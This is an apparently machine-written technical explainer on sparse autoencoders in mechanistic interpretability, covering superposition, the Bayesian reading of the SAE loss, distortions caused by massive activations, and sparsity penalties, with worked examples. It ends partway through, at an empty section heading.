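# Sparse dictionary and attribution methods for finding the internal features behind a neural network's outputs

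## Internal features and sparse codes

Sparse dictionary methods describe what happens inside a trained neural network. A network computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Dictionary methods rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Attribution methods then estimate how much each direction contributed to a particular output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand.

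### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vision model treats small patches of an image in much the same way. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector by itself. Both parts add their results to the vector already there. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the step from one layer to the next, with some details left out, as

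$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)),$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one chosen place for one token or patch. The place can be the residual stream, the MLP or the output of attention, and a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations at each.

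The individual numbers in an MLP's activation are its neurons, and interpretability researchers first looked for features there. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 write plain-language descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. But many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

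### Superposition

One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. If each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions need not line up with single neurons, then a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in representing several features.

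Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested the superposition hypothesis on tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and lost the other three. When the features were rare, it stored all five, but no longer at right angles.

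Why rarity should matter is visible in a short calculation. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of unit-length directions $d_j$, each multiplied by a strength $z_j$. To read off feature $i$, project $x$ onto its direction:

$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j .$$

The leading term is the strength we want, and the sum is interference from the other features present. The interference vanishes if all directions are perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. It stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are present at once. With ten other features present at strength 1 and overlaps no larger than 0.02, the interference cannot exceed 0.2. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension (*From Flat to Hierarchical*, 2025).

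Superposition isn't the only possible source of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried training models so sparse that superposition could not occur, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain this, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens in the remaining cases, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. So a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove that there are underlying clean directions, and the case for superposition in large models has to rest on the results of searching for them.

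### The linear representation hypothesis

The search needs a precise statement of what there is to find. Versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in detail; Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give one in which an activation $x$ in $d$ dimensions is approximately $\sum_i z_i d_i$, under three conditions:

- The dictionary, meaning the full set of candidate directions, is overcomplete: the number of directions $c$ is far larger than $d$.
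- The directions are nearly orthogonal: each has length 1, and no two overlap by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.
- The code is sparse: at most $k$ of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero, with $k$ far smaller than $c$.

The conditions depend on one another. An overcomplete code has more features than dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be exactly orthogonal, and some features can interfere with others. Near-orthogonality keeps the interference from any one feature small, and sparsity limits how many features can interfere at once.

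Mencattini and colleagues judge sparsity by comparing the number of active entries, $k$, with the size of the dictionary, while *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) compares it with the dimension of the activation. The second test is stricter and more informative. Any vector in 1,000 dimensions is an exact combination of 1,000 independent directions, whatever those directions mean, so we learn nothing about the network from a code with 1,000 active entries, even if the dictionary holds a million. The 2023 paper also distinguishes the claim that features combine by addition from the claim that only a few are present at a time. People tend to conflate these claims, but either could be true without the other.

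Some features are not single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work on meaningful features with more complicated geometry, but maintains that sparse coding can still pick up their local structure. The hypothesis is best read as a claim about much of what a network represents, leaving open how much it does not cover.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, the job is to recover both the dictionary and the codes from nothing but a large pile of activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, one for each learned unit, or latent: it takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The decoder goes back the other way. It multiplies each latent's direction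 by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset $b$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c).$$

Here $W$ and $c$ are the encoder's weights and constants. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which can also be interpreted as a probability assumption about noise. The right-hand term is a penalty proportional to the total strength, and $\lambda$ controls its size. Other SAEs fix the number of active latents or learn a threshold for each. The directions must have a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

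Neither term in this loss depends on what the latents mean or on the network's output, so an SAE can score well with latents that correspond to nothing in particular. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the recovery of a true underlying structure as a separate result that needs its own evidence.

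Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation to find its best code. An SAE's encoder produces a code in a single pass, though the code may be worse. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly because they could handle the 8 billion activations used in training. They also worried that a stronger method might find features the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating features in superposition.

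### Three directions in a plane

A dictionary small enough to draw shows what the sparsity term contributes. Take activations with two entries and three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three directions sum to zero, so adding one unit of each to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The activation $(2, 0)$ is twice $d_1$, so the code $(2, 0, 0)$ reproduces it exactly, and so does $(3, 1, 1)$. More generally, $(2+t,\, t,\, t)$ works for every $t \geq 0$. The error term is zero for all of these codes, but the penalty is lowest for $(2, 0, 0)$, because the strengths add up to $2 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. This is also the only code in the family with a single active latent.

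The sparse code $(2, 0, 0)$ may not be the true one. If the network had combined three features at strengths 3, 1 and 1, the activation would still have been $(2, 0)$, so the activation alone can't show which code is correct. Choosing $(2, 0, 0)$ assumes that few features are usually active at once.

In the same picture, a one-pass encoder can go wrong if each latent's encoder weights equal its own direction, with no added constant. On $(2, 0)$ the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negatives to zero gives the correct code, $(2, 0, 0)$. On $(1, \sqrt3)$, the sparsest code without negative strengths is $(2, 2, 0)$, but the encoder returns $(1, 1, 0)$, which has the correct latents at half strength. Doubling the weights would fix this case but make the first one wrong. No other weights would be exact both when one latent is active and when two are. The first latent's weights would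 have to respond with 1 to $d_1$ and with 0 to $d_2$ and $d_3$, but the three responses must sum to zero because the directions do. Three directions in a plane are an extreme case, since each pair overlaps by a half. In a nearly orthogonal dictionary, the overlaps are much smaller, and so are the encoder's errors.

### What is there, what is active and what matters

The plane example separates the activation from the code that a method assigns to it, which are easy to confuse. The network's output is a third thing, and it helps to consider each separately.

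An activation encodes any information that someone could extract from it by any means, for instance with a classifier trained on labelled examples. The active set, meaning the latents that are active, depends on both the activation and the SAE, so a different SAE may give a different set. Which latents cause the output depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Finding out requires an intervention, such as ablation (setting a latent to zero or to its average and observing what changes) or steering (adding or subtracting its direction).

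An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent doesn't necessarily mean the information is absent. A concept may be split across several latents, or a specialised latent may absorb a broader one. For example, a latent for Paris could carry the fact that Paris is a city while the general "city" latent stays at zero. An active latent may also have little to do with the behaviour its label suggests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents for deception in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

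Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who combined a direction that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changes the model's answer through a pathway the model was not using before the edit. Conversely, if a network has two pathways for the same job, removing a latent it uses may not change the output.

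Many latents can be active on a prompt, so finding the ones that cause the output takes a lot of work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used ready-made SAEs for the 26 layers of a Google Gemma model, with 425,984 latents in all. The study compared each prompt with an altered version and scored the latents for their contribution to the output. Only latents whose strength differed between the two prompts could have a nonzero score, which still left about 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example.

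### From images to language models

In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning an overcomplete sparse dictionary for images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the idea to evidence about how the early stages of the visual cortex represent what the eye sees. Researchers later applied the same mathematics to the activations of newer neural networks to help explain them.

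In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to all the residual-stream layers of a language model at once. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the sparse autoencoder (SAE) the standard tool. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) built on an earlier SAE study by Sharkey and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

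In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic extended SAEs to large models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet respectively. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 0.35. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest, which left roughly 12 million working latents in the largest.

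The public collections of 2026 use narrower dictionaries and many more of them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate SAEs for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. For the smaller model, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with a training target of 80 or 160 active per token. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes an even sparser code for the image model DINO, with 8 of 32,000 dictionary directions active per token.

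## What squared reconstruction error assumes about activations

Squaring the reconstruction error amounts to assuming that the part of an activation the dictionary leaves out behaves like Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule makes this assumption explicit.

### From Bayes' rule to the loss

Suppose that an activation with $d$ entries is a sum of dictionary directions, a fixed offset and some noise:

$$x = b + Dz + \varepsilon .$$

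The columns of the matrix $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $z$ is the code, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Suppose also that each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood of the activation, given a code, is then the probability that noise makes up the difference between the two:

$$p(x \mid z) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - b - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

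Bayes' rule combines this with the prior $p(z)$ to give the posterior, $p(z \mid x) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(x)$. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{\|x - b - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(z) + \frac d2 \log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \log p(x).$$

The last two terms are the same for every code, so they have no effect on which code is best. Dropping them and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves

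$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \|x - b - Dz\|^2 - 2\sigma^2 \log p(z).$$

This is the MAP estimate, the single most probable code. If the prior gives each strength an independent exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, then $-\log p(z)$ equals $\alpha \sum_i z_i$ plus a constant, and the result is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$. Other priors lead to other penalties. The penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on assumptions about both the noise and the features, so doubling the assumed noise variance doubles $\lambda$ even if the assumptions about the features stay the same.

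Olshausen and Field used this argument for sparse coding in 1997, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) applies it to SAEs. The correspondence is only approximate in an SAE, because a one-pass encoder may not find the most probable code.

The derivation relies on four premises about the noise:

- It has a Gaussian shape. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, would have led to absolute errors instead of squared ones.
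- It has the same variance in every direction.
- Its typical size is the same for every activation.
- It has nothing to do with the code.

Squared error assumes that the noise variance is the same in every direction, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that two codes are equally probable beforehand, and that one leaves an error of 3 in a direction where the noise variance is 100, while the other leaves an error of 3 where the variance is 1. Their likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-9/200} = e^{-0.045}$ and $e^{-9/2} = e^{-4.5}$, so the first code is about 86 times as probable as the second, even though their squared errors are equal.

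### When one direction holds most of the variance

Researchers usually report squared error as the FVU, the unexplained fraction of the variance. Because squared lengths add up over perpendicular directions, the FVU is an average over directions in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most. Then

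$$\mathrm{FVU} = w \cdot \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w) \cdot \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

If $w = 0.99$, a dictionary that rebuilds PC1 perfectly and nothing else has an FVU of $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, so it explains 99% of the variance. A much better dictionary that also captured half of the remaining variance would explain 99.5%.

Real language models come close to this case, and some go beyond it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports on SAEs trained on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation had entries, and at most 64 latents could be active at once. PC1 accounted for about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance, but reconstructing PC1 alone would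 have explained about 99.89%, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce them, and they help the model create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention from later tokens. Leaving out the first token removes the problem if the massive values occur only there. This reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

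A dominant direction is by itself consistent with the noise model, which doesn't limit the signal's size. It causes a problem because the error is measured in absolute units. An error of 1% on a PC1 component of 3,000, a plausible size for Qwen's massive tokens, adds 900 to the squared error, compared with about 1,170 from everything the SAE misses outside PC1 on an ordinary Qwen token. Training therefore devotes a lot of the SAE's capacity to reconstructing PC1 accurately. On massive tokens in three of the models, Delisle and Tan found that about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along PC1, which left almost nothing for the rest of the activation.

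The size of the distortion depends on how the SAE's developers prepared the activations. In public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the FVU outside PC1 is typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU, but in Gemma Scope 2 it is about twice the total. The problem also affects vision models. SAEs on DINOv2 had a total FVU of 0.013 but an FVU of 0.343 outside PC1.

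Variance can also distort comparisons between models. FVU divides the error by the variance, so the score improves if the variance grows faster than the error. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, attributes the higher variance explained in larger models to their greater activation variance, and reports that the SAEs preserved those models' behaviour less well. This is weak evidence on its own, but the arithmetic is the same as for PC1.

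### Important latents that vanish in a second run

PC1 also affects which latents look important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, then ranked each SAE's latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as matched if the other dictionary had a direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. SAE latents often differ between runs, but the most important ones differed more often than randomly chosen ones. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

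Squared error permits this because there are many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. Let $v$ be the unit direction of PC1 and $u$ any unit direction perpendicular to it, and take two latents with directions

$$d_+ = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} u, \qquad d_- = \tfrac12 v - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} u .$$

The two directions add up to $v$, so when both latents have strength $a$, the reconstruction is exactly $av$, the same as with a single latent along $v$. Since $u$ can be any perpendicular direction, there are infinitely many such pairs, and another seed may produce a different one. Setting the first latent to zero leaves a component $-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} a u$ in the reconstruction that was not in the original activation. When $a$ is in the thousands, this component can badly disrupt the network's output, which makes the first latent look important.

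Delisle and Tan checked this explanation by deleting only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the models, this alone produced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss. The amount of instability also depends on the kind of ablation. When they replaced a GPT-2 latent's positive strengths with other positive values the latent takes, instead of zero, the match rate for the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 83% with no change to the SAE. The same test gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

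These SAEs limited the number of active latents but did not penalize their strength. An L1 penalty grows with total strength, so it favors the single latent, with strength $a$, over the pair, with total strength $2a$. Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the match rate from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. However, the penalty did not produce one clean PC1 latent. Latents partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50, and their total number rose from about 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, though they were now mostly the same from run to run. The right penalty weight can also be hard to find. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of training updates, the same weight left almost no latents active.

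To fix this, Delisle and Tan recommend removing PC1 before training. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction so that the model still receives it. The table gives their results for six of the models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU, standard SAE | FVU outside PC1, standard → PC1 removed | Top-50 match rate, standard → PC1 removed |
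|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 → 0.218 | 6% → 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.004 | 0.141 → 0.137 | 5.5% → 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.008 | 0.255 → 0.243 | 39.5% → 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.009 | 0.227 → 0.223 | 6% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 0.047 | 0.208 → 0.206 | 87% → 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.067 | 0.217 → 0.215 | 92% → 94.5% |

Removing PC1 makes the importance ranking far more reproducible, but it greatly improves the reconstruction only in Qwen. It also requires a new training run and one extra number per token. For an existing SAE, it takes less work to keep the dictionary as it is and drop the latents that point partly along PC1 from the ranking, which gave match rates of 77.5 to 96%.

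The more reproducible latents were also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 latents and edited them to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With PC1 removed, they succeeded 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. The accuracy of classifiers built on a few latents hardly changed.

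### Errors that depend on the activation

If the noise had the same variance in every direction and for every activation, nearly all errors would have about the same length. The squared length of such noise averages $d\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$ times that average. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, the standard deviation is about 3% of the average.

Actual errors vary far more. In Qwen, the squared error outside PC1 averages about 21,000 on tokens with massive activations and 1,170 on the others. In GPT-2 the pattern is reversed, with averages of 247 on tokens with massive activations and 576 on the others. These differences also suggest that the errors aren't Gaussian, at least when pooled across all tokens, because a mixture of small and large Gaussian errors has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. They don't show what distribution the errors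 follow within each group of tokens.

The size of the error is also predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran public SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the squared length of the SAE's error from the activation. On held-out activations, the regression explained 70 to 95% of the variance. It would have explained none if the error were Gaussian noise unrelated to the code, because positive and negative errors of the same size have the same squared length and their effects on the regression cancel.

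Engels and colleagues also predicted the error vector itself, and explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the SAE. These figures are hard to interpret because an activation already includes any noise, so a regression could recover part of even ideal noise from it. Under the equal-variance model, that part is at least as large as the FVU. If an SAE had an FVU of 0.2 and purely random errors, a regression would still explain at least 20% of the errors' variance, and more if the activations varied unevenly across directions.

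Better evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who split each error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder, then trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed its input less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. They conclude that the predictable part probably contains more features that the original dictionary had not learned. If so, some of what the loss treats as noise would be signal. Because features tend to occur together, these unlearned features are probably related to the code.

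A larger dictionary can pick up some of the missing features, but it may not remove the rest of the error. As the dictionaries grew, the remaining error in the middle layers of the two Gemma models stayed about the same size, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers put the remaining error into the running model, it raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size.

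### Equal errors with unequal consequences

A single number for the size of reconstruction errors is useful only if errors of equal size do similar harm. In 2024, Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than random points at the same distance from the original activation, which suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues cite two later studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the difference disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations.

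The replies show that SAEs have no special defect, but they are also evidence against the equal-variance premise. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has little overlap with the directions in which activations vary most, and the model appears to be less sensitive to changes along it. So two errors can have quite different effects even when they have the same length and therefore the same squared error.

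Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have the same reconstruction error and the same sparsity but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proved this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* for linear readouts, which predict some quantity as a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The readouts are ridge regressions, which penalize large weights, and they are refitted after the SAE is applied.

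Two SAEs with the same squared error can differ in how well they preserve a readout's predictions. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and one SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ while another gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Both use one active latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. Consider a linear readout that should return 1 on the first activation and 0 on the second, fitted by minimising the average squared error plus half the squared length of the weights. On the original activations, the penalty reduces the prediction for the first one to 0.5. When the readout is refitted to each SAE's reconstructions, the second SAE preserves that value, while the first changes it to about 0.69. If the readout should return 1 on the second activation instead, the first SAE preserves the prediction for that activation and the second changes it.

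The stretching in this example loses no information, since a readout without a penalty could undo it. But squared error and sparsity can also fail to reveal a real loss. Suppose an activation contains two equally strong features along perpendicular directions, and each of two SAEs keeps a different one. Their errors and sparsity are again identical, even though each SAE has entirely lost the feature that the other kept.

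### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies keep the squared error but weight errors differently. The standard loss is $e^\top e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which changes the loss to $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This assumes that the noise is large in directions where the activations vary a lot. Normalisation divides each activation by its length, which assumes that the noise grows with that length. Filtering leaves extremely long activations out of training.

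Delisle and Tan compared these options with the same number of active latents, except that they used one fewer when they removed PC1. The model's loss is its average prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, so lower is better.

| Treatment of activations | Qwen: total FVU | Qwen: FVU outside PC1 | Qwen: model's loss | GPT-2: model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 | 4.114 |
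| PC1 removed | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 | 4.116 |
| Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 | 4.136 |
| Normalisation | 0.00059 | 0.474 | 2.656 | 4.129 |
| Filtering | 0.315 | 253 | 2.866 | 5.320 |

Whitening gave the best reconstruction outside PC1 in Qwen, but with 2.4 times the total error. In GPT-2 it made the model's predictions slightly worse. Whitening also gives weight to directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, so in practice it needs a correction to keep them from dominating. Normalisation requires storing each activation's length to restore the scale of the reconstruction, and in this comparison it made both models' predictions worse.

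The figures for filtering look very poor because they include tokens that the SAE never saw in training. On GPT-2's ordinary tokens, the SAE trained with filtering did slightly better than the standard SAE. The public Qwen Scope dictionaries also use filtering and show the same pattern. On all tokens, their FVU outside PC1 is typically about 100 times their total FVU, but after filtering it is only about 3% higher at the early and middle layers. Filtering is reasonable for studying only ordinary tokens, provided that nobody runs the SAE on the others.

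A more direct approach is to train the dictionary to limit the reconstruction's effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For a small reconstruction error $e$, this divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 e^\top F e$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to error in each direction. This has the same form as the whitened loss, but the weights come from the model's behaviour and can differ from token to token.

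Training with this penalty takes more computation, because each step has to run the later layers of the model as well as the SAE. According to Deshpande, Karvonen (2025) recovered much of the benefit with less computation by using a short round of such training at the end. The penalty also protects only the information that the model uses for its output on the training text, not information that someone might want to read off for another purpose.

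Deshpande's remedy targets that information by adding a penalty for disagreement between readouts fitted to the original activations and readouts fitted to the reconstructions, averaged over many random targets. In three pairs of SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, the penalty cut this disagreement by 10.6 to 11.4% with no loss in reconstruction, but each training step of the SAE took about 21% longer. The new SAEs did clearly better on 67 to 69% of random targets, and the standard ones on 9 to 10%. With the new SAEs, GPT-2's output on ordinary text stayed, on average, at least as close to the original as with standard SAEs, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

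## Sparsity penalties as assumptions about how many features are active

The squared error expresses assumptions about noise. The other term of the MAP estimate, $\log p(z)$, expresses assumptions about the code. Dividing the earlier objective by two keeps the arithmetic simple:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac12\|x - b - Dz\|^2 - \sigma^2 \log p(z).$$

Suppose each strength follows a Laplace distribution with scale $\beta$, whose density is $\frac{1}{2\beta} e^{-|z_i|/\beta}$. Up to a constant, the prior term then equals

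$$\lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

The L1 penalty, named after the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), corresponds to a Laplace prior on feature strengths. If strengths can't be negative, only the positive half of the Laplace distribution applies, and that half is the exponential prior behind the SAE loss. A prior with a smaller scale assumes weaker features and gives a larger penalty.

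An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every active latent, however strongly it activates. Researchers also use "L0" for the average number of active latents per token.

### Shrinkage in one dimension

For a single latent $z$ with no offset, an activation of $x = 3$ and an L1 weight of 1, the quantity to minimise is $\tfrac12(3-z)^2 + |z|$. For positive $z$ its slope is $z - 3 + 1$, which is zero at $z = 2$. The total there is 2.5, compared with 3 at $z = 3$ and 4.5 at $z = 0$, so the minimum is at $z = 2$. With an L0 penalty of 1 instead, the total is 1 at $z = 3$ and 4.5 at $z = 0$. Any other value incurs the same penalty plus some error, so the minimum is at $z = 3$.

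For a positive activation $x$, an L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda$ and returns zero if nothing is left. An L0 penalty returns $x$ unchanged if $x^2/2$ exceeds the penalty $\lambda$, which means $x > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, and zero otherwise. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoders of common SAEs from these rules by running one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, starting from a code of zeros. With an L1 penalty, this step gives a ReLU with $\lambda$ subtracted from its input. An L0 penalty gives JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations. One step is guaranteed to find the best code only if the dictionary's directions are perpendicular.

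The L1 answer is one unit too low, an effect called shrinkage. Under a Laplace prior, each extra unit of strength lowers the log probability by the same amount, however clearly the activation supports it, so the estimate is always too low. If ten perpendicular features are active, each loses $\lambda$, and the squared error is $10\lambda^2$ even with a perfect dictionary. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that these low strengths distort the reconstruction and can damage the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

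Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid shrinkage by splitting the encoder in two. One part is subject to the sparsity penalty and determines which latents are active, while the other sets their strengths without a penalty. In the example, the first part might still compute 2, but any positive value would let the second part return 3.

### Exact zeros from a continuous prior

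A draw from a Laplace distribution has zero probability of being exactly zero, because the distribution is continuous. Yet the MAP estimate is exactly zero whenever $|x| \leq \lambda$, because the prior has a sharp corner at zero. Moving $z$ a small distance $\delta$ from zero towards $x$ lowers the error term by about $|x|\delta$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. If $|x| < \lambda$, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the estimate stays at zero. A Gaussian prior has no corner, and its penalty grows with $\delta^2$. For any nonzero $x$, a small enough move therefore lowers the error more than it raises the penalty, so the estimate is zero only if $x$ is.

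The zeros therefore come from reporting the most probable code. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, the MAP estimate is 0, but the posterior mean strength is about 0.24, and the posterior assigns no probability to a strength of exactly 0.

L1 is better understood as a convenient substitute for counting active features than as a literal Laplace prior. Under that prior, every feature is always present to some degree, and only about 10% of draws lie within a tenth of the prior's scale from zero, whereas an SAE with 80 of 16,000 latents active sets 99.5% of them to zero. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* uses L1 as a substitute for counting and checks the results on synthetic activations with a known number of active features. Counting the nonzero entries of the L1 codes gave too many. Dividing the total strength by the largest strength gave an estimate close to the true number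 for up to about 20 active features, then levelled off.

Whether an SAE's feature activations reach exactly zero also depends on the encoder's activation function. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) notes that ReLU produces exact zeros, while softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, only gets close to zero.

### Which rules are priors

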